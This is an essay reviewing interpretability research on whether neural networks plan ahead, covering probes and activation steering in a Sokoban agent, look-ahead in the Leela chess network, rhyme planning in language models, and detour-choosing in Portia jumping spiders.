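Bush and colleagues looked for a plan inside the network. They guessed that it would keep track of two facts about each square: whether the agent would later step onto it, and if so from which side, and whether the agent would push a box off it, and if so which way. Each fact has five possible values, one for each direction and one for "never". The correct values depend on what the agent goes on to do, so the researchers could label the squares only after the agent had finished the level.

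Each probe had only 160 weights and took as input the 32 numbers that one layer stored for one square. The researchers trained the probes on 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000 others. Since the agent never uses most squares again, a probe could be right most of the time by always predicting "never". They therefore scored the probes with macro F1, which gives the five possible answers equal weight and penalises both false alarms and misses.

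The probes did far better than baseline probes that were given only the board. Adding the eight neighbouring squares to a probe's input helped the baseline considerably but made little difference to probes that read the network's memory. The network therefore stored most of the information about a square's future at that square, and the probe didn't have to compute it from the surrounding squares.

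The researchers drew the decoded answers on the board as arrows, and the arrows formed paths that usually linked boxes to targets. These paths meet the first condition for planning because they represent sequences of future actions and their effects. The arrows often contained mistakes, especially about the agent's own path, but they became more accurate while the agent stood still.

### Routes that the network drops

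Bush and colleagues' evidence for the second condition, that the agent evaluates its plans, comes mainly from changes in the arrows. In one level, the arrows first showed a box going down a corridor to the nearest target. This route couldn't work, because the box would have blocked the corridor and kept the agent from getting behind it to push it round the corner. Within a few updates, before the agent had pushed the box there, the arrows changed to a longer route that worked.

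In other levels, the arrows first led two boxes to the same target, then changed to lead one of them elsewhere. The researchers also added a wall across a planned route after the agent's first step, and the arrows changed to a route around it. When the researchers removed a wall to open a shortcut, the arrows changed in three of the five levels shown but not in the other two.

This is the weakest part of the case. The researchers took most of these examples from levels they designed to make plans easy to see, and they don't report how often such corrections happen in ordinary play. A network that gradually improves a guess will also drop some bad routes, and someone who knows why a route is bad may read that reason into the change.

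In one test, a box and a target lay at the far end of a corridor, and another box stood beside a target at the entrance. Pushing the nearer box onto its target first would block the corridor for good. To solve at least half the levels, the agent needed no extra time with the shortest corridors, then one, two and three steps of waiting as the corridors got longer. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, arrows extended from the far end back toward the entrance during the wait. When they reached the entrance, the agent's planned first push changed.

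The test shows that information from further away takes longer to affect the agent's decision, but not how the network uses that information. The delay is what one would expect if the agent had to work out the consequences of blocking the corridor. However, any signal travelling along the corridor would take longer to arrive from further away, even one that meant only "keep this square clear".

### Steering the agent

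Bush and colleagues tried to steer the agent onto longer routes in 400 levels. In 200 of them, it could walk a short or a long way to the boxes, and in the other 200, it could push a box along a short or a long route. They changed the agent's memory to mark the short route "never" and added an arrow at the start of the long one. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they used random weights.

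| Layer changed | Agent's path, probe's weights | Agent's path, random weights | Box's route, probe's weights | Box's route, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The control results varied a lot between sets of random weights, so a disturbance can sometimes send the agent the long way by luck. Even so, the probes' weights did much better on average, which is good evidence for the third condition, that plans influence what the agent does. For the agent's path, the success rate fell sharply without the "never" part of the intervention, so the researchers had steered the agent partly by blocking a route.

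Another of their experiments used 200 more levels with a corridor that the agent could easily block. The agent solved none of them without extra time. The researchers then added a single arrow marking that the agent would later step into the corridor, and changed nothing about the box at the entrance. When they added the arrow to the second layer, the agent often pushed the box out of the way and solved the level. Adding it to the third layer was much less effective. An arrow for the box itself worked better in the third layer than in the second, where it did no better than random weights.

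Bush and colleagues suggest that the network checks its plans for conflicts at the second layer or between the second and third. If so, it detected that the box would be in the way and changed the box's route. I find this more persuasive than the examples of changing arrows, because the researchers altered one part of a plan and the agent adjusted another part to fit. But they proposed this explanation after seeing which layers worked.

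### A network that paces

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC agent and tested it on the hardest standard levels instead of specially designed ones. Their probe for box movements predicted at least 90% of them 50 steps in advance. One researcher belonged to both teams, so the work was not entirely independent.

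They then tried to change the direction of individual moves. With the box probe, they succeeded in 49% of cases on average, or 82% if it was enough for any of the three other directions to work. With the probe for the agent's own path, they succeeded in only 7%. Bush and colleagues had success rates of over 90%, but in levels where the boxes were all in one area and the agent only had to choose how to get there. In hard levels, the routes of the boxes largely determine where the agent has to walk, so changing the agent's path alone would leave most of the plan intact.

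The agent also resisted some changes to the boxes' routes, mostly those that would have got a box stuck. It might have predicted that the box would get stuck, or it might have had a habit of not pushing boxes against walls. Taufeeque and colleagues mention a third possibility, which is that they had changed the plan for only one square and the rest of the network's memory still conflicted with the change.

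The agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. It usually does this in the first few steps of a level, much as a rat hesitates at a junction. The plans decoded at the start of a circle were worse than those decoded at the same stage of other games, with an F1 score of 51% against 68%, but they improved faster during circles than at other times.

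An agent might circle because it needs time or because it is trying to get into a better position. The researchers tested these explanations by making the agent stand still whenever it was about to start a circle. In at least 60% of levels, it then made the same moves as before for at least 30 steps, which suggests it mainly needed the time. Making it wait for six steps at the start also eliminated about three-quarters of the early circles.

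Taufeeque and colleagues distinguish having a plan from searching for one, which they define as generating several possible plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the best. They found strong evidence that the network has a plan but little evidence that it searches for one. A probe for the value of each plan failed, and the benefit of extra time didn't match the number of positions a standard search algorithm would have examined. They conclude, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search. They are right to be cautious, since the network may store values in a form their probe couldn't detect.

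*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) partly explains how the network builds its plans. Some parts of its memory each stand for a direction, and a high number at a square means that a box there will be pushed that way. The connections between these parts encode how each push changes a box's position, which gives the network part of a model of the game. The network uses these connections to extend plans forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and it puts negative numbers at obstacles.

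This strengthens the case for the second condition. If the network builds a route by working out where each push would take the box, and obstacles count against a route, then it predicts some consequences and uses them to shape the plan. But the mechanism is more like checking whether each step is possible than judging how good the whole plan is.

### A chess engine without its search

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. When researchers remove the search, the network processes each position once through 15 layers and gives each legal move a probability. It can't delay a move to compute for longer, but its rating on the chess site Lichess is still over 2600.

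This network has no built-in search, but Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) explain in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* that it was trained to predict which moves the full engine's search would favour. We can't tell from its playing strength alone whether it learned to look ahead for itself or to recognise the kinds of position in which the search prefers a certain move.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, were the first to report look-ahead in this network. They began with 900,000 chess puzzles that each had one winning move. They removed the puzzles that a weaker version of the network could solve, to find positions where look-ahead was likely to matter, and those that Leela failed, because they had no reason to expect it to represent the correct continuation there. About 22,500 puzzles remained. The results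 therefore apply to selected positions, and the researchers don't claim that Leela looks ahead in all of them.

In one puzzle, White moves a knight to the square g6, Black takes it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The researchers count each player's turn as a move, so the rook's move is the third. If Leela looks ahead, information about h4 should affect whether it moves the knight.

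Leela keeps a separate list of numbers for each square, so it is easy to test whether its choice of move depends on the numbers for a particular square. Jenner and colleagues made a second version of each position with one small change, such as an extra piece, that altered Leela's choice but had little effect on the weaker network. They then used a method called activation patching, in which they ran Leela on the original position but replaced its numbers for one square, at one layer, with those from the changed position. If Leela's preference for the correct move falls, that preference depended on information in the replaced numbers.

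Patching the square of the third move at layer 10 reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, which would lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the first move's own square and the square where the positions differed, patching even the most important of the other squares reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would lower 50% to 37%.

They also found a component that often carries information from the square of the third move to the square of the first. Switching off the connection between those two squares, a single number out of about 1.5 million of its kind, reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe identified the correct third move with 92% accuracy.

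These results show that a square where the player will move later already affects the choice of the first move. The reason is less clear. A player who recognised a familiar mating pattern, without looking ahead, would also need information about h4, because that square is part of the pattern already on the board. The weaker network helped to exclude patterns that it had also learned, but Leela is larger and may have learned more. Patching the opponent's reply made little difference, which is odd because the third move often depends on that reply. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply was usually obvious.

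### Further ahead, and two lines at once

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) looked for later moves in the same network. A probe detected some information about the seventh move, the player's own fourth, but with low accuracy. In patching experiments, some later squares also affected the first move. Probes also found information about the opponent's replies, but patching those squares still had no significant direct effect.

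How far the network looked ahead depended heavily on the type of puzzle. The connection Jenner and colleagues had found was important when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved, and especially when checkmate followed, but another component mattered more in some longer puzzles without checkmate. Cruz also found that the same sequence of captures and moves had similar effects whether it came early or late in a line. This suggests that the network reuses some of its methods, but Cruz says he can't definitely tell whether it does so by looking ahead or by recognising patterns.

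He also studied 609 puzzles in which Leela was about equally likely to choose either of two good moves. If Leela compares the moves by where they lead, damaging its information about the later part of one line should make it favour the other. When he patched the third move of either line, Leela often did favour the other.

The network's probabilities for all legal moves must add up to one, so making one move less attractive always raises the probabilities of the others. Cruz's result matters because the probability of the move that became less attractive depended partly on a square that the player would use only later in that line. Leela therefore seems to score some moves using information about what could follow them, which is close to evaluating them by their consequences. However, a network that recognised a separate pattern for each line could behave in the same way.

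### Solutions that the network loses

Sandmann and colleagues worked out which move Leela would choose if its computation stopped at each layer. In many puzzles, which they call forgotten puzzles, the correct move ranked first at some layer but not at the last one. Using criteria similar to those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. In nearly half of the forgotten puzzles, the winning line ended in checkmate.

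An early layer might have found the right move by luck, so the researchers repeated the earlier tests on these puzzles. Patching the square of the third move still had an unusually large effect. Probes identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. The effects were somewhat smaller, but the look-ahead still seemed to be working. In 63% of cases, the correct move was still ranked first until the last part of the final layer.

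Something else must have changed the network's choice. About 87% of the forgotten puzzles involved a sacrifice, and in 68% the network replaced the winning move with a quiet one. The researchers suggest that it had learned a prior, a tendency it applies in every position, towards safe play. This preference is usually sensible but wrong in these positions.

To test this, researchers changed the activations near the end of the network so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a more general set of puzzles, its success rate rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, and random changes helped much less.

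This is good evidence that caution helps keep the network from playing the winning moves, but weaker evidence that the change simply let it play solutions it had already found. With the same change, the network solved about a third of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before. Chess puzzles often reward bold moves, so a bolder network will do better at them even if it had not already found the solutions. The researchers also used a conventional chess program's measures of threats and king safety, which may not match what Leela has learned.

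Leela's training does not seem to have taught it to prefer the wrong moves in these positions. The search used in training chose the correct move in 99.4% of them, so training would have rewarded that move. The last layer does improve Leela's play overall. In a tournament between the layers, the full network was rated 2268, and the version that stopped one layer earlier was rated 1670.

### One plan at a time

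Taufeeque and colleagues' definition of search requires several plans and a choice between them, which planning in the sense used here does not require. Someone on the way to the station may think of one route, remember that the bridge is closed, and think of another. They have evaluated the first route by predicting what would happen if they took it, without comparing it with the second.

The Sokoban agent probably plans without comparing alternative routes. It takes the shorter of two good routes, but a route that grows from both ends joins up sooner if it is shorter. The agent could therefore follow the first complete route without ever considering the other.

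Planning requires evaluation as well as look-ahead. If the network drew arrows from a box to a target and followed them whatever lay in between, it would use information about future moves, but it would never reject a move because of where it led. The dropped routes and the negative numbers at obstacles suggest that the DRC agent also checks whether a route is possible. Whether that check counts as evaluation depends on how broadly we define the term.

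Researchers could rely less on selected examples by testing thousands of ordinary levels. They would add a wall across the network's planned route in half of the levels and just beside it in the other half. If the network evaluates its routes, it should drop blocked routes far more often than unblocked ones. The researchers could then suppress the negative numbers at the new wall. If the network uses those numbers to reject routes, it should now keep the blocked route.

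Leela certainly compares its options, since it scores every move and prefers the highest-scoring one, but a network made entirely of heuristics would do this too. The comparison is evidence of planning only if the scores depend on predicted consequences. The best evidence that they do is Cruz's result with the two lines.

### Plans that don't decide the move

If Leela does plan in these puzzles, it may have planned even in the ones it got wrong, because the third condition requires an agent's plans to influence what it does, but not to determine it. In one forgotten puzzle, the network gave the winning move a probability of 5.8%. This fell to 1.0% when the researchers cut the connection that carried information back from the third move. The look-ahead was still raising the probability of the right move, but other influences outweighed it.

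This makes Leela more like a chess player who sees that a sacrifice wins but doesn't dare to play it. We would normally say that this player had planned. The general who compares campaigns and then follows orders is different, because his comparison has no effect.

If the network always plays its most probable move, raising a move's probability from 1.0% to 5.8% doesn't change what it plays. Someone who requires a plan to affect the actual move would therefore say that Leela didn't plan on that occasion. I think it makes more sense to say that it planned unsuccessfully, since the same process does decide its move in other positions, but this is a disagreement about how to use the word "plan".

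The forgotten puzzles also show how a wrong choice can mislead an observer. Someone who saw only Leela's final moves might conclude that it couldn't find a checkmate two moves away. The adults who fetched the wrong tools could have given a similar impression. Researchers can check whether Leela had a plan that it didn't follow, but when a jay hides its nuts in the wrong compartment, they can usually observe only where it put them.

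## Language models that may choose a rhyme in advance

A language model writes text one word or piece of a word at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece, and one is selected. A reader can't tell from the finished text whether the model had selected a later word in advance. Asking the model isn't reliable either, because it may describe a method it didn't use. Rhyming couplets are a convenient place to look for a plan because the first line limits how the second can end, and the model has to write several other words before it reaches that ending.

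Lindsey and colleagues describe two ways a model could write the second line. It could improvise, writing words that make sense and looking for a rhyme only when it reaches the end. Or it could plan, picking the end word before it starts the line and then writing towards it. A model that improvises may reach a point where no rhyming word makes sense, but English has so many rhymes that it will often find one that does. If the model plans, a representation of the end word should be active before the line begins, and changing that representation should change both the end word and the words that lead up to it.

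### Rabbit and habit

The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They then traced the computation behind "rabbit" in their more readable replacement for parts of the model. This replacement uses features, which are components that each tend to respond to one recognisable thing, such as a word, a sound or a topic.

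Important features were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. The end of "grab it" activated features for the rhyming sound, which activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features then made the model more likely to end the line with "rabbit". The researchers had expected the model to improvise, with features for sound and meaning together making "rabbit" more likely only at the last moment.

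The researchers checked this by changing the activations of Claude itself. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model tended to write that his hunger was "a powerful habit". This changed the middle of the line as well as its end, because a habit doesn't need the comparison "like a". The trace had suggested this, since the "rabbit" features also promoted features that are active before comparisons.

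In another test, the researchers suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and added a feature for "green", which they had found in a different poem. They tried this at each position in the text separately, and it affected the last word only when they did it at the line break. A general push towards the word "green" would presumably have worked from other positions too.

They also added "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the added word in 70% of cases. One poem began with the moon's gentle light, and its second line normally ended in "night". With "rabbit" added, the model wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit." The line no longer rhymes, but it makes sense, so the model did more than put a rabbit where "night" had been. (One of the published lines ends in "hare", so the feature may represent the animal as well as the word.)

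This 70% measures what the model does with a target once it has one. The evidence on how often it chooses a target for itself is weaker, because the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. Their replacement model may have lacked features for some of the words, or the original model may sometimes improvise.

In 2026, Gurnee and colleagues reported a similar result, in which swapping an internal "fight" for "light" changed the line. But Claude's weights are not public, so outsiders can't repeat these experiments on the same model. Other researchers turned to open models but first had to decide exactly what would count as planning.

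### Words that change when a later word disappears

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, turned the rabbit result into a test with two requirements. First, a feature must encode a future word, which the researchers check by listing the words that the feature makes more likely. Second, suppressing the feature early must change the next word and at least one other word before the future word, and must remove the future word from the output. If a feature matters only just before the future word appears, they call the behavior improvisation. They leave a case undecided if the word was already in the prompt, since the model may be copying it, or if suppression produces nonsense.

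They applied the test to Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. (The last number in such names gives the model's size in billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.) Given the same line about the carrot, it wrote, "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." The line rhymes, but none of the features behind the earlier words met both requirements. The features for "habit" had an effect only at the last word. They seemed to combine two cues from the first line, the sound of its ending and the idea of compulsion in "had to grab".

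Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, tested the same model and the still smaller Llama 3.2 1B. In one prompt, a four-line poem stopped just before its last word, which should have rhymed with "about". He suppressed the features for that rhyme and added one for "around", trying each position in turn. The probability of "around" stayed near one in 20 million at every position except the last, where it rose to 46%. He first described this as a replication of the planning site in Claude. According to a July 2026 correction, however, intervening at the line break has no effect in these models. Intervening just before the rhyme would also work on a model that improvises, so his results fit those of Nainani and colleagues.

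But Gemma-2-2B did meet both requirements on some programming tasks. In one task, it had to build the largest possible number from a list of digits, and its correct program began by sorting them. The model wrote "digits" before "sort", but a feature for "sort" was active before it wrote either word. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model wrote a program that began differently, never sorted anything, and failed its checks. The version of the model that was not trained to follow instructions also planned in this sense, but less effectively.

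Another of their examples shows a weakness in the test, which is that a feature can point to a later word and influence everything in between without being active because of that word. The program had to compute tetrahedral numbers (the number of balls in a triangular pyramid) by a formula that includes *n* + 2. The researchers traced the plan for the "2" back to a feature at the word "find" in the instructions. At each word, a model of this kind has information only about the text so far. So unless the prompt had already mentioned tetrahedral numbers, the activity at "find" can't have depended on the formula. Suppressing it may just have interfered with how the model read the task.

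### An accountant

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026), by two researchers of whom Ameisen also worked on the Claude study, sets two conditions too, but it is stricter about the words leading up to the planned word. Forward planning means that a representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word. Backward planning means that the same representation also causes the model to produce earlier words that prepare for the later one.

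They give simple examples of why weaker evidence is not enough. If a model always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6, ..., a probe could predict its output many steps ahead, but the task needs no planning. In another example, a model reads "The capital of Texas" and continues "is Austin". A representation of Austin may be active at "Texas" and later cause the model to write "Austin". This is forward planning, but the model would have written "is" whatever the capital was called, so it did not write "is" to prepare for "Austin".

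The unfinished sentence "Someone who handles financial records is" provides a short test of both conditions. The natural continuation is "an accountant", and the article comes before the word that determines it. In Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, features for "accountant" are already active when the model reaches "is". They activate other features that favour "an", so the model writes "an".

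When Hanna and Ameisen switched off the planning features in sentences of this kind, the model became less likely to write the correct "an". In sentences where the model had wrongly written "a", they multiplied the planning features by five, which made "an" much more likely. Multiplying randomly chosen features didn't. Neither change to the planning features had much effect when the correct article was "a". This would make sense if the model writes "a" by default and uses information about the coming word only to switch to "an".

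A simpler explanation is that "accountant" and "an" occur together so often that the feature for "accountant" directly favours "an". To test this, the researchers boosted the planning features while holding all other features fixed, so that only the direct influence remained. The effect was much weaker, which suggests that the intermediate features for "an" matter. It's also possible that the model treats "an accountant" as a single unit, like a long word. Hanna and Ameisen reply with another task, in which five dogs become one and the model has to continue "Now there" with "is 1" instead of "are". The model probably doesn't store "is 1 dog left" as a unit.

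Only the larger models did this reliably. Qwen3-14B chose "an" in more than 80% of the sentences that required it, while the two smallest models always wrote "a". Models smaller than 14B could work out how many dogs were left but didn't use that number to choose the verb before it, so they wrote things like "there are 1 dog".

The same Qwen3-14B showed much less planning when it wrote couplets. Hanna and Ameisen gave the models 985 first lines, and the 14B model rhymed about 60% of the time. It usually wrote most of the second line with little sign of a planned ending. Near the end, features that activate when a line is about to finish caused the model to attend to the end of the first line and retrieve the sound it had to match.

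At the end of the first line, the researchers then suppressed the features for the original rhyme and boosted those for a different one. The larger models ended the next line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time, and other words in that line also changed. To test whether these changes made the new rhyme more likely, the researchers removed the last word and let the steered model finish the line. The model was about as likely to produce the new rhyme after the original words as after the new ones.

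In a small minority of couplets, the researchers did find features for a specific end word shortly before it appeared, such as features for "night" just before the model wrote "in the night". Adding such features while a model was writing a story sometimes made it produce the whole phrase, and larger models did this more often. If this is planning, it covers only a phrase, not a whole line.

### Information the model has but doesn't use

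Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, looked for where a model stores its upcoming rhyme. They distinguish places where a probe can decode the rhyme especially well, which they call "planning-compatible" evidence, from places where altering the activations changes the rhyme, which is the only evidence they call "causally active".

They trained probes on 1,000 couplets and tested them on 200 others, using models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. In ordinary prose, a probe predicting the word eight places ahead did no better than a prediction based only on word frequency. In the couplets, probes at the line break did far better at predicting the rhyme, which was also about eight places ahead. They also did better than probes at the first word of the second line, although that word is closer to the rhyme. In Qwen3 and Llama-3, this difference was clear only in the largest model.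 In Gemma-3, it grew from 11 percentage points in the smallest model to 38 in the largest.

A probe could succeed at the line break because the model had copied information there from the end of the first line, even if the model never used that information later. Ma and Rui therefore used activation patching, as Jenner and colleagues did to study look-ahead in a chess network. They took pairs of first lines that differed only in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear", patched activations from the "fear" line into the "fright" line, and checked whether the second line now rhymed with "fear".

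In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, this worked well at the rhyme word but hardly ever at the line break. Gemma-3-27B was the only model in which the line break mattered. In its early layers, the rhyme depended on the activations at the last word of the first line. Around layer 30, this effect dropped sharply and the effect at the line break rose. Patching the line break at layer 33 redirected 63% of the couplets (95% interval 48% to 78%). The interval is wide because the test used only five pairs of first lines, and the rate for individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%. A second method, with more data, gave rates of 85% to 95% and showed the same contrast between the models.

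Five attention heads, components that move information from one position to another, account for most of this. Ma and Rui still redirected 57% of the couplets when they let only these heads carry the new rhyme to the line break.

This is good evidence that Gemma-3-27B uses what it stores at the line break, but the test doesn't show much about whether it writes towards a particular word. The model could store the sound "-ear" there and use it only when it reaches the end of the line. It would also be a mistake to conclude that a model doesn't plan because it doesn't use the line break. Qwen3-32B could look back at "fright" while writing the first word of the second line, choose "night", and plan the rest of the line around it. Ma and Rui measured how the line ended, which doesn't distinguish these possibilities. Doing so requires examining the words between the line break and the rhyme.

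### Rhymes without the first line

Maar and colleagues did examine them, in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. To steer each model, they added the difference between its average activations for two rhymes to its activations at a single position, much as Lindsey injected concepts. In one example, a house of reddish brick had "stood for years, enduring every trick". When they steered the model towards rhymes with "pain", the house endured "sun and rain" instead.

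Steering at the last word of the first line worked in all the models. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B, which fits Ma and Rui's results. But success at the last word can't by itself distinguish planning from improvisation, because a model that improvises will also change its rhyme if it takes the rhyme sound from the position of "brick" and steering has put the sound of "pain" there.

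In a more informative test, the researchers took second lines that a model had written, removed the last word of each, and deleted the first line. The model then had to finish, for example, "And stood for years, enduring every", with no sign that this had been part of a rhyme. If it had written those words to lead up to "trick", it should be more likely than usual to end with "trick" or a word that rhymes with it. All the models chose the original rhyme more often than chance would explain.

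Subject matter could explain some of this. A line that follows one about a bird's wing may well end in "sing" without any planning. Steering helps to rule this out, because the first line stays the same while the target changes. Steered lines led to the new rhymes about as often as unsteered lines led to the old ones. However, the steering may also have introduced a subject, because an average taken from lines that end in words like "night" and "light" probably contains something about darkness and lamps as well as the sound.

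Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is universal, even in models with 1 billion parameters. Whether a given model plans, though, depends a good deal on the test:

| Model | Task | What the test requires | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | the carrot couplet | suppressing a future word changes the words before it (Nainani and colleagues) | fails |
| Gemma-2-2B | some programs | the same | passes |
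| Qwen3-14B | "an accountant" | a planned word produces words that prepare for it (Hanna and Ameisen) | passes |
| Qwen3-14B | couplets | the same | mostly fails |
| Qwen3-32B | couplets | the line leads to its rhyme even without the first line (Maar and colleagues) | passes |
| Qwen3-32B | couplets | changing the line break redirects the rhyme (Ma and Rui) | fails |
| Gemma-3-27B | couplets | the same | passes |

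The two results for Qwen3-32B are compatible, since a model can prepare for a rhyme without storing it at the line break. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn to plan piecemeal, wherever planning reduces their errors enough to justify the capacity it uses, which would explain the differences between tasks.

Hanna and Ameisen's couplets are harder to reconcile with those of Maar and colleagues, because both groups asked whether the middle of the line helps the model reach the rhyme. Model size may explain part of the difference, since Hanna and Ameisen's results came closer to showing backward planning in their larger models. Their test may also have missed weak effects, because their rule for finding rhyme features missed many of those features and their steering changed the rhyme less than half the time. They also kept steering the model towards the new rhyme while it finished the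 line, which could hide a small contribution from the words in the middle. Running both tests on the same couplets from the same model would show whether the methods really disagree.

### Preparation or breadcrumbs

A model can contain information about later words even if it isn't preparing for them. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two explanations for such information. In pre-caching, the model computes something that is no use for the next word because it will help with later ones. In the breadcrumbs account, the model computes only what helps with the next word, and some of this happens to be useful later.

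Wu and colleagues separated the two by changing how a model learns. Normally, when a model predicts a word badly, training also adjusts how it processes the earlier words, so it can learn to prepare for later ones. Wu and colleagues blocked those adjustments, a method they call myopic training. A myopic model can still use information from earlier words, but training doesn't teach it to store information there for later use.

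They first tried this on an artificial task in which each answer depended on a difficult calculation for each of the ten previous inputs. An ordinary model learned to do each calculation in advance and made very small errors. The myopic models did only a little better than one that always answered zero, so doing well on this task required pre-caching.

Then they trained the small language model GPT-2 on ordinary text both ways. The usual measure of error is the loss, which for each word is

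loss = −ln(probability the model gave to the word that actually came next)

averaged over the text. The ordinary model had a loss of 3.28 and the myopic one 3.40, so the myopic model gave the right word about 11% less probability on average. A model that couldn't look back at all had a loss of 5.33. The myopic model therefore kept about 94% of the benefit of looking back, which favours breadcrumbs. In further tests with models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, pre-caching became more important as the models got larger.

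Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, tested the breadcrumbs account on Gemma-2-2B. They switched off one feature at a time and compared its effects:

*Q* = total change in later predictions ÷ change in the prediction of the next word

A feature with a high *Q* does more for later words than for the next one, as a pre-cached feature should. Rofin and colleagues also fitted a simple predictor that used the model's activations to guess words up to five places further on. If the information about later words came from pre-caching, the predictor should have relied mostly on features with a high *Q*, but it relied on them less than on the others. They call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs.

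Another of their experiments shows that preparation can matter a great deal. They trained very small models on simple children's stories, and the loss was 2.53 with ordinary training but 3.29 with myopic training. On average, the myopic models gave the right word less than half the probability that the ordinary models gave it. The myopic models learned grammar about as well, so pre-caching seems to have helped with something more complex.

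These studies measure text in general, and a model might plan its rhymes even if it prepares for very little else. Ma and Rui's probes found no useful information about words eight places ahead in prose but plenty in couplets, so the information about the rhyme is probably not just a by-product of predicting the next word.

Breadcrumbs are also compatible with planning. People who write couplets often have the rhyme in mind before they write the line. A model learning to predict their next word would benefit from guessing the rhyme, because a poet who wants "rabbit" is more likely to write "like a". The "rabbit" features would then help predict the next words, so even myopic training could produce them. Wu and colleagues ask why training gives a model certain features, but whether the model plans depends on how it uses those features when it writes.

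### A target that nobody has checked

In Claude's couplet, the "rabbit" features represent a future word, so they meet the first of Bush and colleagues' conditions for planning. They also influence what the model writes, which meets the third. It is much less clear whether the model evaluates its plan by predicting its consequences.

Two candidate words were active at the line break, and the model used "rabbit". But it may have done so because "rabbit" goes with carrots, without predicting what sort of line either word would lead to.

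In the "accountant" example, the model predicts that word because it is the answer, and then chooses the article that fits. This is look-ahead, since a later word determines the current one. But here too, the model could be following a rule that puts "an" before words like "accountant", without comparing what would happen after "a" and after "an".

A model that settles on a single target may still evaluate it, just as an agent that follows a single route in Sokoban may still evaluate that route. The model could pick "rabbit", find that no sensible line ends with it, and drop it. None of these experiments observed a model doing this. The 25 poems even suggest that Claude doesn't check very strictly, since it usually accepted "green" or "rabbit" as a target where neither rhymed. But the researchers forced those words on the model, perhaps strongly enough to override a check that would normally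 have rejected them.

*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) examines what it calls branch awareness, meaning whether a model considers valid continuations other than the one it goes on to produce. It reports that models keep some information about these alternatives, which counts against the idea that a model always commits to one continuation and loses the rest. The finding doesn't show that models evaluate the alternatives, because a model can retain two options without working out where either leads.

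A better test would make one rhyme harder to reach without mentioning it. In the carrot couplet, Claude's line ending in "rabbit" used a comparison, while its line ending in "habit" did not. Researchers could tell the model to avoid comparisons in the second line. If it evaluates possible rhymes by how it would reach them, the "rabbit" features should weaken at the line break and the "habit" features should become stronger than them, before the model writes any of the second line. Telling it to avoid questions instead should make no difference, since neither line uses one. A single couplet would prove little, because a line can end in "rabbit" without a comparison. The researchers would need many couplets whose two most likely endings call for different constructions, and they would have to predict before running the test which ending each instruction should favour.

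## Borderline cases: jumping spiders, slime moulds and the vagueness of the word

More experiments could show whether Claude checks that a sensible line leads to "rabbit". If it turned out not to check, people might still disagree about whether it had planned. Simpler organisms make it easier to separate what an agent does from whether to call it planning. Jumping spiders and slime moulds can both find their way along routes that seem to require planning.

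### Spiders that lose sight of their prey

Portia is a genus of jumping spiders that hunt other spiders, often in the prey's own webs. Nobody has counted the neurons in a jumping spider's brain, but *Arthropod Intelligence?* (Cross, Carvell and colleagues, 2020) cites estimates in the tens of thousands for much larger spiders. Jumping spiders have very sharp eyesight, and Portia often takes a long detour to its prey, losing sight of it on the way.

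Tarsitano and Jackson (1997), in *Araneophagic jumping spiders discriminate between detour routes*, tested whether Portia can choose such a route in advance. Each spider started on top of a platform 25 cm high, from which it could see two dishes. A raised route of poles and ramps led to each dish, and a dead spider hung just above one dish as a lure. Once the live spider climbed down, the rim of the dish hid the lure until the spider was well along the route. They tested each of 624 laboratory-raised spiders only once, so none could learn the correct route by trial and error.

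In some of the 12 arrangements, the spider had to walk away from the lure to reach the right route, and in others it had to walk past the start of the wrong one. The arrangements formed six pairs, and the two in each pair differed in which dish had the lure. In five pairs, the spiders' choices depended significantly on where the lure was. In the sixth, too few spiders chose a route to tell. Many spiders chose neither route, especially around midday, and most of those wandered about the base and left.

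In *The execution of planned detours by spider-eating predators*, Cross and Jackson (2016) surrounded the platform with water, which these spiders avoid, to rule out short cuts. All 15 species of spider-eating jumping spiders they tested chose the right walkway significantly more often than the wrong one. Cross and colleagues report 251 correct choices and 15 wrong ones, a success rate of 94%.

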